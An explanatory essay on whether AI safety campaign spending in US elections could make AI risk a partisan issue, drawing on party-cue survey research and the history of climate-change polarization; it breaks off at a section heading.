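# Could AI safety money make AI risk a partisan issue?

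## The worry about one-party money, and who is spending

Since late 2025, people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm have put tens of millions of dollars into US elections. AI safety money is political spending by people or groups whose main aim is stricter rules on advanced AI. Much of it pays for advertisements supporting candidates who have written such rules or promise to. Investors and technology executives who want lighter rules spend on a similar scale.

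Some people in the AI safety movement worry about what will happen if the movement's money goes mostly to one party, most likely the Democrats. Opinions on AI risk could then become a sign of party membership, as opinions on climate change did, and politicians in the other party would have a reason to oppose safety rules whatever the rules contained. The forum essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* says people have already begun to see AI safety as "kind of left-coded". That impression is common but isn't based on polling.

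### The chain from donors to laws

The worry breaks down into five steps, and each depends on the one before:

1. Donors who care about AI safety give mainly to one party's candidates.
2. Politicians, reporters and voters come to link the cause with that party.
3. The other party's leaders turn against the cause.
4. Voters follow their leaders, so the other party's supporters turn against it too.
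5. Laws stall for want of votes from both parties, or a new government reverses them when power changes hands.

Any of these can fail. Donors may not care much about party. In *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a near single-issue donor writes that a candidate's party matters less than strong support for AI safety, and guesses that many people who work on the problem feel the same way. Such donors could still end up giving to one party if its candidates have the strong records on AI safety, but party loyalty wouldn't keep them there.

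The public may also fail to notice the money. As the Substack writer danieleth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the industry planned to run advertisements that praise or attack candidates over issues like health care or inflation and never mention AI. Voters who watch them don't learn which party wants AI rules. But reporters and rival campaigns can read donation records. A commenter under *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* recalled that people who want to show that an organization is partisan search its employees' contributions and publish what they find, though the commenter admitted that the concern was speculative.

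Party leaders must answer to voters as well as oppose rivals, and money does not reliably determine their positions. The industry side's main super PAC paid for advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, but he still came out for state AI rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Voters can also keep a view that their leaders have dropped. danieleth reads the polls as showing that both Democrats and Republicans want more regulation of AI.

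A state where one party holds both the legislature and the governor's office can pass AI laws without any help from the other. In Congress, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster (a refusal to end debate), and the president can veto whatever passes. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the industry's main network, told reporters after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". He has an interest in saying so, but he is right about the threshold. Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but President Donald Trump is a Republican, so any federal AI law in the next two years needs his consent or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, by the research group AI Impacts, concluded that partisanship made environmental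 laws harder to pass and executive action less steady, with the caveat that this is one movement's history.

The parties' disagreement over AI rules could also have caused the one-sided donations. If Democratic politicians came to favour stricter rules before safety donors gave any money, a donor with no party loyalty who backed only candidates favouring those rules would still give mostly to Democrats. The donation records would look the same as if the money had caused the disagreement. The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether Republican leaders became less supportive of AI rules before or after the money arrived.

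The parties could also divide over AI without any push from safety donors. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the industry's biggest donors gave mainly to Republicans while Democrats campaigned against technology companies. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, Innovation Council Action, a non-profit supported by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on how far they support President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose. Republicans who face a scorecard like that have reason to treat AI policy as a test of loyalty to the president. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that bipartisanship is unstable because opponents of a cause work to break it, so careful giving by the cause's supporters may not be enough.

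### What polarization means

Issue polarization is a widening gap between the two parties' leaders or voters on one issue. It can happen without any fall in overall support. Imagine a country with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, where 60 percent of each party want a law that makes AI companies test their most powerful models before release. A few years later, 80 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans want it. The national average is still 60 percent, but the gap between the parties has grown from zero to 40 points, and a Republican senator who votes for the law would now be going against most Republican voters.

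A partisan identity issue is one where people take a person's stance as a sign of party membership. In the invented country, support for the testing law at first gave no clue to someone's party. After the change, two-thirds of supporters are Democrats (80 of 120, if each party has 100 voters) and three-quarters of opponents are Republicans (60 of 80), so a stranger could guess someone's party from their stance fairly well. But a wide gap isn't enough, because people also have to notice it and attach meaning to it. The parties might differ by 40 points over an obscure farm subsidy without anyone judging a neighbour by it. Once people do attach meaning to the gap over the testing law, a Republican who supports the law risks looking like a Democrat.

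Leaders and voters can polarize at different speeds, or one group can do so without the other.

### How money reaches American elections

In elections for Congress, voters normally choose each party's candidate in a primary, and those candidates face each other in the general election in November. Many districts lean so heavily to one party that the primary effectively decides who gets the seat. According to danieleth, each dollar also has more effect in a primary, because the first advertisements make an unknown candidate's name familiar, while later ones have to change minds, which is harder.

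Spending on contests within a party complicates the idea of one-party money. A donor who backs one Democrat over another in a safe Democratic district does nothing to help Democrats beat Republicans, but records count the gift as money for a Democrat. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections.

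Hard money is what a donor gives directly to a candidate's campaign, and the law limits its size. For 2025 and 2026, one person can give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 in all, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains. A hundred colleagues who each give the maximum can put $700,000 into a single campaign. Giving may hurt some of their careers. The near single-issue donor mentioned above reports that people who want government jobs fear that a gift to a Democrat will make it harder to work in a Republican administration.

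A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government could not cap donations to groups that only spend independently. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces the court's reasoning to the Supreme Court's view that independent spending carries no risk of corruption. Super PACs must publish their donors' names, but if a donor is an organization, the public may never learn where the money came from.

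A 501(c)(4) is a non-profit "social welfare" group, named after the section of the tax code that covers it. It may lobby without limit, and it may campaign in elections as long as campaigning is not its primary activity (Chung 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). It reports its large donors to the tax authority, which generally does not make their identities public.

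Preemption is when a federal law or order overrides state laws, in this case those on AI. Congress has passed no general AI law, but several states, including New York and California, have passed rules for the developers of powerful models. A federal law that preempted state AI laws and set weak standards could therefore leave the country with fewer rules than it has now. Republicans in Congress have tried several times to preempt state AI laws and failed.

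### The two rival networks

**Leading the Future** launched in August 2025, led by Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto. Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Its affiliated super PACs are Think Big, for Democrats, and American Mission, for Republicans. It wants a single, light set of federal rules, and it copies Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friends and punish opponents in both parties.

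**Public First** followed some months later as a counterweight. Its founders are two former U.S. House members, Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah. Its central organisation, a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action, works with three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First PAC for both. The AI company Anthropic is the network's largest known donor. The network wants AI companies to disclose how they manage risks, and it opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards than the states have.

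Both networks have an arm for each party, and their policies are closer than their fights in the primaries suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that both accept some guardrails, such as child protection, and that they disagree most about preemption. Even there, the division isn't sharp. Carson told CNBC that with a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Vlasto denied that Leading the Future opposes state laws and cited its support for New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of powerful models. But his network backed that law only after the governor had weakened it, and spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had pushed the stronger version.

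Meta, the owner of Facebook, also runs its own super PACs, including one for each party. According to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*, Meta has put $45 million into a group that fights state AI bills.

### Where the safety money comes from

Much of the known money comes from people who build AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave $1 million, Sledge reports. Individuals who have given directly to the Public First super PACs include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what their designers intend), and Peter Lofgren, a researcher there. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had also given to his group.

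Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It presented the first gift as support for policies that "aren't partisan" (Anthropic, 2026), and it states that the recipient may not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. The gifts probably still help the election work indirectly, since other donors no longer have to pay for the group's polling and public education.

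Nobody outside the group can say who supplied much of the rest. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* compared the group's transfers with its disclosed gifts and found that at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors had passed through Public First Action to its super PACs by the spring. The article contrasts this with Leading the Future, whose super PAC names all its donors, although that network also funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI. The secrecy matters for the worry about one-party money because the public can see which candidates the safety super PACs supported but cannot check whether the anonymous donors' other giving favors one party.

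Several things suggest that more money is coming. When the plan for Public First became public, its backers spoke of $50 million to $100 million for the 2026 elections. By June 2026 the group said it had raised over $80 million, $20 million of it within ten days. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, its organizers credit a backlash against the industry's spending. Cohen likewise said he gave to counteract the other side. Potential donors also include early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, danieleth notes, and people with stakes like that could match the industry's donors dollar for dollar.

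Much of this is based on claims by fundraisers, who benefit from looking strong, and their plans can shrink. Carson told CNBC in July that his group would spend in 50 to 60 races. NDTV Profit counted 17 congressional candidates backed by the group, though Carson's figure may have included state races. The industry's money may not grow either. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

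## How party cues turn a shared concern into a partisan one

Few voters have had a reason to form an opinion on testing rules for advanced AI. Many will still answer a pollster's question about them, and their answer may depend on whether they have heard where a politician they like or dislike stands. A party cue is a signal that a party or its leaders support or oppose something, and an out-party cue is one from the party a voter opposes. Researchers have tested the effect of these cues in dozens and perhaps hundreds of survey experiments, according to Tappin and Hewitt's *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*. On average, people move towards the position of the party they prefer and away from the other party's. The size of the shift varies a lot between studies, and researchers still disagree about why people shift.

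### How a voter without a view gets one

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen argues in *Party Over Policy* (2003) that people expect other members of their group to share their values, so they treat the group's judgment of a policy as evidence about whether it fits those values. In his example, a Republican who learns that other Republicans support a government job-training programme will think of the programme as conservative. She will then notice that it teaches useful skills, where she might have seen it as giving money away, and think more about helping people to help themselves than about cutting spending. She will experience these as her own reasons for supporting it.

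The same process could work in the opposite direction for an AI testing law. A Republican might see the law as a check on powerful technology companies if she first hears of it from Republican senators, but as red tape if she first hears of it from Democratic ones.

Cohen expects this to happen under two conditions. The policy must be open to interpretation, so he thinks cues have less effect on abortion or the death penalty, where people already know what is at stake for them. The party must also seem relevant to the question, as it would not for a question about kitchenware. AI rules are easily open to interpretation, but whether party seems relevant to them depends on how visibly the two parties have taken sides.

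Political scientists distinguish "hard" issues from "easy" ones. A hard issue seems to demand technical knowledge or careful calculation, so people look for shortcuts. An easy issue sets off a familiar reaction that doesn't change much. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, concludes that climate change began as a hard issue for everyone and turned into an easy one for many people as it became part of party identity. She thinks conventional ways of building agreement have almost no chance after that point. If she is right, cues matter most while an issue is new, because people with a settled reaction no longer need the shortcut.

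### Cohen's welfare experiments

Cohen tested his account on 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong party ties and strong feelings about welfare. He gave them what looked like a newspaper article about a state welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan that offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance and a guaranteed job when benefits ended. Others read about a harsh plan that offered $250 a month and partial insurance, with a lifetime limit of 18 months. The article also reported that 95 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the plan, or the reverse.

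The students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals gave it an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it an average of 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 without. The content of the plan had no direct effect on either group. Yet when Cohen asked the students what had shaped their opinions, they put the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government near the top, and what typical Democrats or Republicans believe at the bottom.

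The students could tell the plans apart. In a second experiment, with 54 liberals, those who read nothing about the parties rated the generous plan 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. When Cohen attributed the harsh plan to Democrats and the generous one to Republicans, the harsh plan scored 5.00 and the generous one 3.20. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare were as susceptible as the rest. In a similar test on conservatives, party information also reversed the preference. Students who saw party information said they had read the article as closely as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details, so Cohen doubts that they were merely being lazy.

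The idea that people reinterpret a policy to suit their party has more mixed support. Cohen expected party information to make the conservatives list more favourable thoughts about the plan their party backed, but it didn't. In a fourth experiment, though, he found that party information changed what students assumed the policy contained and which moral values they connected with it.

These effects are very large and would probably be smaller in the general population. Cohen selected committed partisans, told them that the parties were almost unanimous, and quoted politicians arguing each side's case. In a version with 29 liberals and no quotations, the generous plan's rating fell from 5.20 without party information to 4.07 when Democrats opposed it. That drop of 1.13 points was smaller than the comparable drop of 1.55 with quotations.

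In a result Cohen had not predicted, both groups of students rated a plan higher when its backers seemed to be going against type. With Republican support, the generous plan averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. The opposite pattern for Democratic support was weaker and only marginally significant. Voters tend to expect Democrats to favour regulation, so a Republican who proposes AI rules might gain some credibility from the surprise, though this extrapolates a long way from a finding about students and welfare.

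### Following, backlash and no effect

Cohen's articles always gave the positions of both parties. A liberal who disliked a Republican plan could have been following the Democrats who opposed it or reacting against the Republicans who proposed it, and his figures can't show which. The difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to pass a law.

Suppose Democratic leaders start to campaign for the testing law in the earlier invented example, where 60 percent of each party supports it. The figures below are also invented.

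| Response to the Democratic leaders | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | All voters in favour | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Democrats follow their leaders | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| Republicans react against them | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |

The gap between the parties is the same whether Democrats follow their leaders in supporting the law or Republicans turn against it in a backlash. But if Democrats follow their leaders, the law gains support and keeps its Republican majority, whereas a backlash removes that majority without adding any Democratic support.

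Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, measured separately how people respond to endorsements from their own party's leader and from the other party's. During the 2008 presidential campaign he asked people about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, on which Barack Obama and John McCain had taken the same position. He randomly divided respondents into three groups, all of which read a description of the policy. One group read nothing more, one learned that Obama supported the policy, and one learned that McCain did. In his 2014 summary for AJPS, also titled *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson reports that McCain's endorsement did not increase support among Republicans, nor did Obama's among Democrats. But Democrats were more likely to oppose a policy that McCain endorsed, and Republicans were more likely to oppose one that Obama endorsed. An endorsement from President George W. Bush likewise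 had no effect on Republicans but turned Democrats against the policy. When Nicholson compared named politicians with party labels, his results suggested that the politicians, rather than the labels, polarized people.

Nicholson attributes the reaction to dislike of the other party's leaders, but a voter could react the same way without disliking them. If she expects Democratic leaders to want things she doesn't, their enthusiasm for a bill gives her reason to suspect that it contains some of those things. She may learn less from her own party's leaders, because she has probably guessed their position already. And if most people in her party already support the policy, there are few left for a leader's endorsement to persuade.

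Nicholson's finding that people ignore their own party's leader looks less secure than his finding about backlash, since other researchers have often found people following. Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on some policies, so Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, showed people real statements of his in one direction or the other. Many respondents moved with him in either direction, above all strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics and, more surprisingly, self-described conservatives. Barber and Pope conclude that loyalty to the group shapes opinion more than ideology does. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* reports Hill and Huber's finding that, even without a famous leader to follow, people adjust their positions when they learn how each party voted on a bill in Congress.

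If Republicans respond to Trump on AI as they did in Barber and Pope's study, his position could matter more to them than any number of donations to Democrats. Their opinions could then also swing back if he or a successor changed course.

Researchers have also tested party cues on a climate initiative in Washington State, first with 504 voters and then with 1,178 in a preregistered replication. The gap between the parties was larger when the researchers presented Democrats as the endorsers than when they presented Republicans. A wider gap alone doesn't show whether Republicans recoiled from the Democratic version or Democrats warmed to it. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that backlash played a large part in how Republicans came to doubt climate change.

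Endorsements can also lower support overall. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Endorsements vs. information* worked with health authorities to test messages about vaccines and masks. Messages from partisan endorsers often reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement polarized responses. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely polarized people. COVID was already a partisan issue by then, and voters may be less sensitive to endorsements on AI, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a politician's endorsement can do no harm.

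### Arguments still work

The best evidence suggests that party loyalty doesn't override everything else, so a safety group might still be able to persuade voters after their party's leaders had come out against AI rules. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, describe a September 2021 survey of people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden the year before. More than 5,000 people took part, according to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023). The survey covered 24 policy issues and used 48 messages that argued against the position of a respondent's own leader. Before giving an opinion on an issue, a respondent saw the leader's position, the opposing message, both, or neither.

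For example, some Trump voters read a paragraph against waterboarding suspected terrorists, which cited a Senate report on how rarely such methods had produced reliable intelligence. Some of them also learned that Trump supported the practice. The paragraph shifted readers towards its conclusion by a similar amount whether or not they had learned this. Across the 24 issues, leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did, but knowing a leader's position did not make people discount an argument against it.

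A hypothetical example shows how this differs from blind loyalty. Suppose a leader's opposition lowers his voters' rating of the AI testing law by 0.6 points, and a good argument for the law raises it by 0.3. If voters follow the pattern that Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found, those who encounter both end up 0.3 points lower, because the argument keeps its full effect. If loyalty blocked the argument, they would end up 0.6 points lower. The leader's opposition lowers the rating in both cases, but in the first the argument makes up half of the drop.

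Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently repeated the analysis and ran additional checks, and the results held up. That rules out a fluke of the statistical method, but the original survey still has limits, some of which MIT Sloan lists. Other arguments might have produced other results, and respondents saw only a leader's position, without the talking points that friendly media would normally add. The main test also used only leaders whom respondents had voted for, so it is better evidence about whether people follow their own leaders than about whether they react against opposing ones.

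More information may also weaken the cue. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found in two large experiments that party cues had less influence on people who had received information about the policy. Getting people to think harder made no difference, which fits with Cohen's attentive students. The effect of information is a little harder to reconcile with the 2023 study, because if an argument and a cue simply add together, neither should shrink the other. Perhaps a description of what a law does reduces how much readers have to guess from who supports it, while an argument for or against the law does not. But Cohen's students had plenty of detail about the welfare plans and still followed their party.

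Many voters know almost nothing about the bills in question, so both party cues and plain information from AI safety groups could influence their views.

### How long a cue lasts

Most researchers ask for an opinion minutes after they show the cue, often on the same page of the survey. An effect that disappeared within hours would matter very little in elections. In January 2021, Tappin and Hewitt surveyed American adults online about five issues, including foreign aid, a single-payer health system and sales tax on online purchases. On each issue, respondents saw either no cue or the opposing positions of Trump and Obama. Three days later, Tappin and Hewitt asked respondents for their opinions again, and 773 people completed both surveys.

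The cue moved people about half a point towards their own party on a seven-point scale, and about half of that shift remained after three days. Tappin and Hewitt did not ask some participants for any opinion in the first survey, to check that people weren't just repeating their earlier answers. The effect lasted at least as well in that group.

A quarter of a point is a small shift, and the researchers had picked issues on which earlier work had found at least moderate cue effects. Participants saw cues from both leaders together, so, as with Cohen's articles, the shift combines following one's own leader with reacting against the other. We also can't infer much about effects after three months from results after three days. The effects of persuasive writing seem to last longer. Tappin and Hewitt cite experiments in which newspaper opinion pieces kept about half their initial effect for up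 to a month.

On the other hand, Tappin and Hewitt's respondents saw each cue only once. A voter in a contested state may hear the same politician attack the same law every week, and the effects of repeated cues could build up, even though the effect of a single cue fades.

### New technologies, including AI

Most of these experiments concern welfare, immigration and other subjects on which the parties have fought for decades. Solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, is a better comparison with AI. Like advanced AI, it is unfamiliar to most people, and its possible harms are large and uncertain. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment that varied the party of the person who delivered the information. On a scale from 0 to 10, support among Republicans was 3.48 when the messenger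 was not from their party and 3.85 when the messenger was a fellow Republican. Among Democrats, a messenger from their own party raised support from 5.54 to 5.95.

Trust in the messenger changed much more, by about 1.0 points among Republicans and 1.3 among Democrats. People relied largely on party to judge the speaker, but much less to judge the technology. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a new issue out of party politics, although trust in the messenger may matter more over time if voters keep hearing about the technology from the same people.

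The parties also started about two points apart, a gap several times the size of the messenger's effect. Their voters can disagree about a technology for reasons that have little to do with who is speaking.

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, applied this kind of test to AI. They analysed American news coverage and then ran a preregistered experiment in a nationally representative survey. They randomly varied both what a message said and who delivered it, so that they could separate the effect of the content from the effect of the source, and then measured support for policies that regulate AI. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, the loss of jobs to automation, and the social effects of large language models. All three were prominent in the news at the time, and some, such as racial bias, were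 already associated with one party. Loss of control over advanced AI has fewer such associations, so voters' reactions to a messenger on bias or jobs may be a poor guide to their reactions on catastrophic risk.

### A donor is not a party leader

Survey researchers show a politician's name and position to everyone in the treatment group. A donation reaches voters much less directly. For it to act as a party cue, a voter would have to hear about the gift, know that the donor cares about AI safety, notice that most of the money went to one party, and conclude that the party itself supports the donor's cause. Research on campaign finance would have to establish how many voters hear about such gifts. In Nicholson's comparison of politicians with party labels, the label "Democrat" seemed to polarize people less than the name of a particular Democrat, so a donor nobody has heard of would probably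 polarize them even less.

A field experiment gives some idea of what paid advertising can do when the party cue is obvious. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) describes a $100,000 YouTube campaign in October 2021 that showed millions of users a 27-second compilation of Trump's remarks about COVID vaccines on Fox News. The researchers compared counties that received the advertisements with counties that did not, and estimated an extra 103 vaccinations per treated county, or about 104,000 in all. If that is right, each extra vaccination cost about a dollar. But the evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about one time in ten. The advertisements also showed Trump himself, which is probably a much stronger cue than a donation.

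The surveys could also understate the effect of party cues in everyday life, because they leave out months of repetition, sympathetic television hosts and friends who take the same side. They also mostly measure support for a policy, which can shift by half a point without a voter starting to see the policy as part of her party identity.

Donations could still matter through the politicians who receive them. A Democrat who wins with the help of AI safety money may talk about AI more often, and a Republican rival may attack her for taking it. Either way, voters would hear about AI from a politician whose party they know, which is the situation Cohen, Nicholson and the others tested.

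## How climate change became a partisan issue in the United States

Survey experiments follow people for minutes or days, while the history of climate change shows how opinion shifted over decades. Republican and Democratic voters broadly agreed about the environment in the late 1980s and now disagree about it more than about almost anything else. Researchers have offered four main explanations, which attribute the split to different people, and only some of them give AI safety donors much reason to worry.

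### When the gap opened

The longest run of polling comes from the General Social Survey, which in most years from 1974 to 2012 asked thousands of Americans whether the country spent too little on the environment. *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (Heninger, 2024) uses this survey to trace the partisan split. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want more spending, and support was falling in both parties. Support rose sharply in the 1980s, faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade. After that, Democrats' support stayed roughly level while Republicans' fell steeply.

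The partisan gap on global warming itself has similarly widened. Gallup has asked since 1997 whether people expect it to pose a serious threat to them or their way of life, and the gap between the parties grew from 15 points that year to over 50 in 2021. The gap on whether people worry "a great deal" about it grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, according to Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*.

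Members of Congress divided much earlier. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, scores each member out of 100 by how often they vote the way it wants. In the 1970s Republicans averaged between 30 and 40 and Democrats mostly between 50 and 60, according to the sociologist Riley Dunlap's calculations for Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Money to GOP Grows, and So Does Climate Divide*. The journalist Peter Dykstra gives the averages for 1980 in *Keeping score on the environment* (2021) and those for 1990 in *Meet the Zeroes*.

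| Who | Measure | Year | Democrats' lead over Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| House members | Environmental votes | 1980 | 17 points (54 to 37) |
| House members | Environmental votes | 1990 | 28 points (68 to 40) |
| Senators | Environmental votes | 1990 | 33 points (65 to 32) |
| Voters | Country spends too little on the environment | Late 1970s | About 10 points |
| Voters | Country spends too little on the environment | About 1990 | Close to zero |
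| Voters | Global warming will seriously threaten them | 1997 | 15 points |
| Voters | Global warming will seriously threaten them | 2021 | Over 50 points |

During the 1980s, the parties in the House moved apart even as their voters moved closer together. The gap grew because House Democrats' average score rose while Republicans' barely changed. The League picks new votes each year, so small changes mean little, but the long-term trend is clear. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, found that the effect of party on members' scores has grown continuously since the late 1970s. LSE (2024) plotted scores from 1970 to 2018 and showed that the gap in both chambers widened faster after 1990.

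### From the ozone treaty to Gore's film

Republican presidents still supported large environmental agreements in those years. Ronald Reagan backed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. His administration also did much to create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. In 1992, under George H. W. Bush, the Senate approved the United Nations' framework treaty on climate change without recording how each senator voted. That treaty set no binding limits on emissions.

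Al Gore led hearings on climate research as a Democratic congressman in the early 1980s, after the Reagan administration cut funding for the research. When Bill Clinton chose him as his running mate in 1992, the Sierra Club and other environmental groups that had mostly kept out of party politics endorsed the pair.

In 1993, the new administration proposed a tax on energy, called the BTU tax because it measured energy in British thermal units. The plan was a poor fit for climate policy because it exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, which also emit very little carbon dioxide. Industries asked for exemptions, and each one the administration granted encouraged others to ask. Congress eventually passed a much weaker tax on gasoline instead. Supporting the BTU tax hurt members of Congress in the 1994 midterms, when Republicans won the House for the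 first time in 40 years, although gun control and Newt Gingrich's decision to run a national campaign also contributed to the Republican victory.

In 1997 governments met in Kyoto to agree on binding cuts in emissions. The Senate had already resolved unanimously that it would not accept a treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones. Gore flew in to rescue the talks, and the resulting Kyoto Protocol placed no limits on developing countries. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority.

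The administration had campaigned for the treaty, and conservative think tanks had campaigned against it. Surveys before and after the debate found little change in the share of the public who believed that warming would happen or who wanted the government to act. The totals stayed steady because strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position while strong Republicans had moved away from it. Opinion on the invented testing law described earlier followed the same pattern.

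Some Republicans continued to support climate policy. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger set up a system of tradable emission permits in California, and Senator John McCain co-sponsored a bill for a national one. Gore's 2006 documentary about the dangers of warming, *An Inconvenient Truth*, encouraged a new generation of activists but did not change overall opinion, and the gap between the parties kept growing.

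### Did activists choose a side?

Heninger, who wrote a longer report on this history for AI Impacts, thinks the split came from choices that particular people could have made differently. A 2021 Pew survey asked people in 17 rich countries whether they would change how they live to help limit climate change. In seven of them, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, people on the left and right gave similar answers. The gap in the United States was almost twice as large as in any other country surveyed. General hostility between parties can't explain the difference, because people in France and South Korea report party conflict about as strong as Americans do. A sudden Republican turn to small government can't explain it either, because Reagan already believed in small government when he supported environmental treaties.

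Heninger concludes that individuals' decisions must explain the partisan split. In his account, environmentalists naturally allied themselves with Gore and other rising Democrats but did not look for similar allies among rising Republicans. He thinks they had time to do so, since as late as 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate science. Even in 2006, Gore might have reduced the partisan effect of his film by making it with McCain or Schwarzenegger.

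He advises other movements to start by building alliances in both parties, with congressional staff and think-tank analysts as well as politicians, because personal relationships often matter more than a consistent ideology. He also thinks a movement should keep seeking support from both parties after a split begins. In his view, environmentalists in the late 1990s may have given up on Republicans because the issue already looked partisan, and it then became far more partisan. He concludes from the BTU tax and Kyoto that a badly designed proposal that loses can do lasting harm by giving opponents something to campaign against.

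He also warns against mission creep, the gradual spread of a group's goals beyond its original purpose. Environmental organisations now take liberal positions on many unrelated questions, and he points out that fewer people agree with a group about the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict than about the environment alone. He recommends local campaigns, where party leaders often haven't taken a position for voters to copy. He also wants activists to admit uncertainty and to keep factual claims separate from policy demands, since people who reject the policy may otherwise reject the facts too. None of this advice deals directly with campaign donations.

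Heninger blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists. He focuses on environmentalists because other activists can control similar choices of their own.

In a mock peer review on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer wrote that they would have recommended rejecting Heninger's report. The reviewer objected that Heninger lists the explanations that seem reasonable to him, discards most of them and accepts what remains, which is a weak method when history has many tangled causes. The reviewer also objected that he never specifies what environmentalists should have done and what would have followed. His suggestion of a Republican ally seemed to the reviewer to assume that activists could create a Republican Al Gore. The reviewer found very little evidence that congressional Republicans and conservative think tanks were open to an alliance, and none that environmentalists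 dealt only with Democrats. Heninger acknowledges that it is unclear when environmental groups took up other causes, which weakens his point about mission creep.

The reviewer found it somewhat convincing that Clinton and Gore were partly to blame for the partisan divide on climate. But without Gore, perhaps neither party would have pressed for serious action, and he nearly won the presidency in 2000. So an alliance that polarized the issue could still have been a reasonable gamble.

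Heninger has acknowledged, in reply to a similar objection, that comparing countries or decades does not provide a counterfactual, though he finds such comparisons helpful. Some testimony also suggests that activists did not ignore the right. One former environmental lobbyist remembers winning some fights in the 1990s by working with the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and other conservative groups. By 2001 those coalitions were breaking down, partly because conservative organisers were enforcing party discipline and the partners feared for their reputations and funding. If that is typical, activists tried to work with both parties and the right withdrew. The international comparison shows that people can care about climate change without dividing by party, but it can't show that American activists caused the division.

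### Backlash against Democratic messengers

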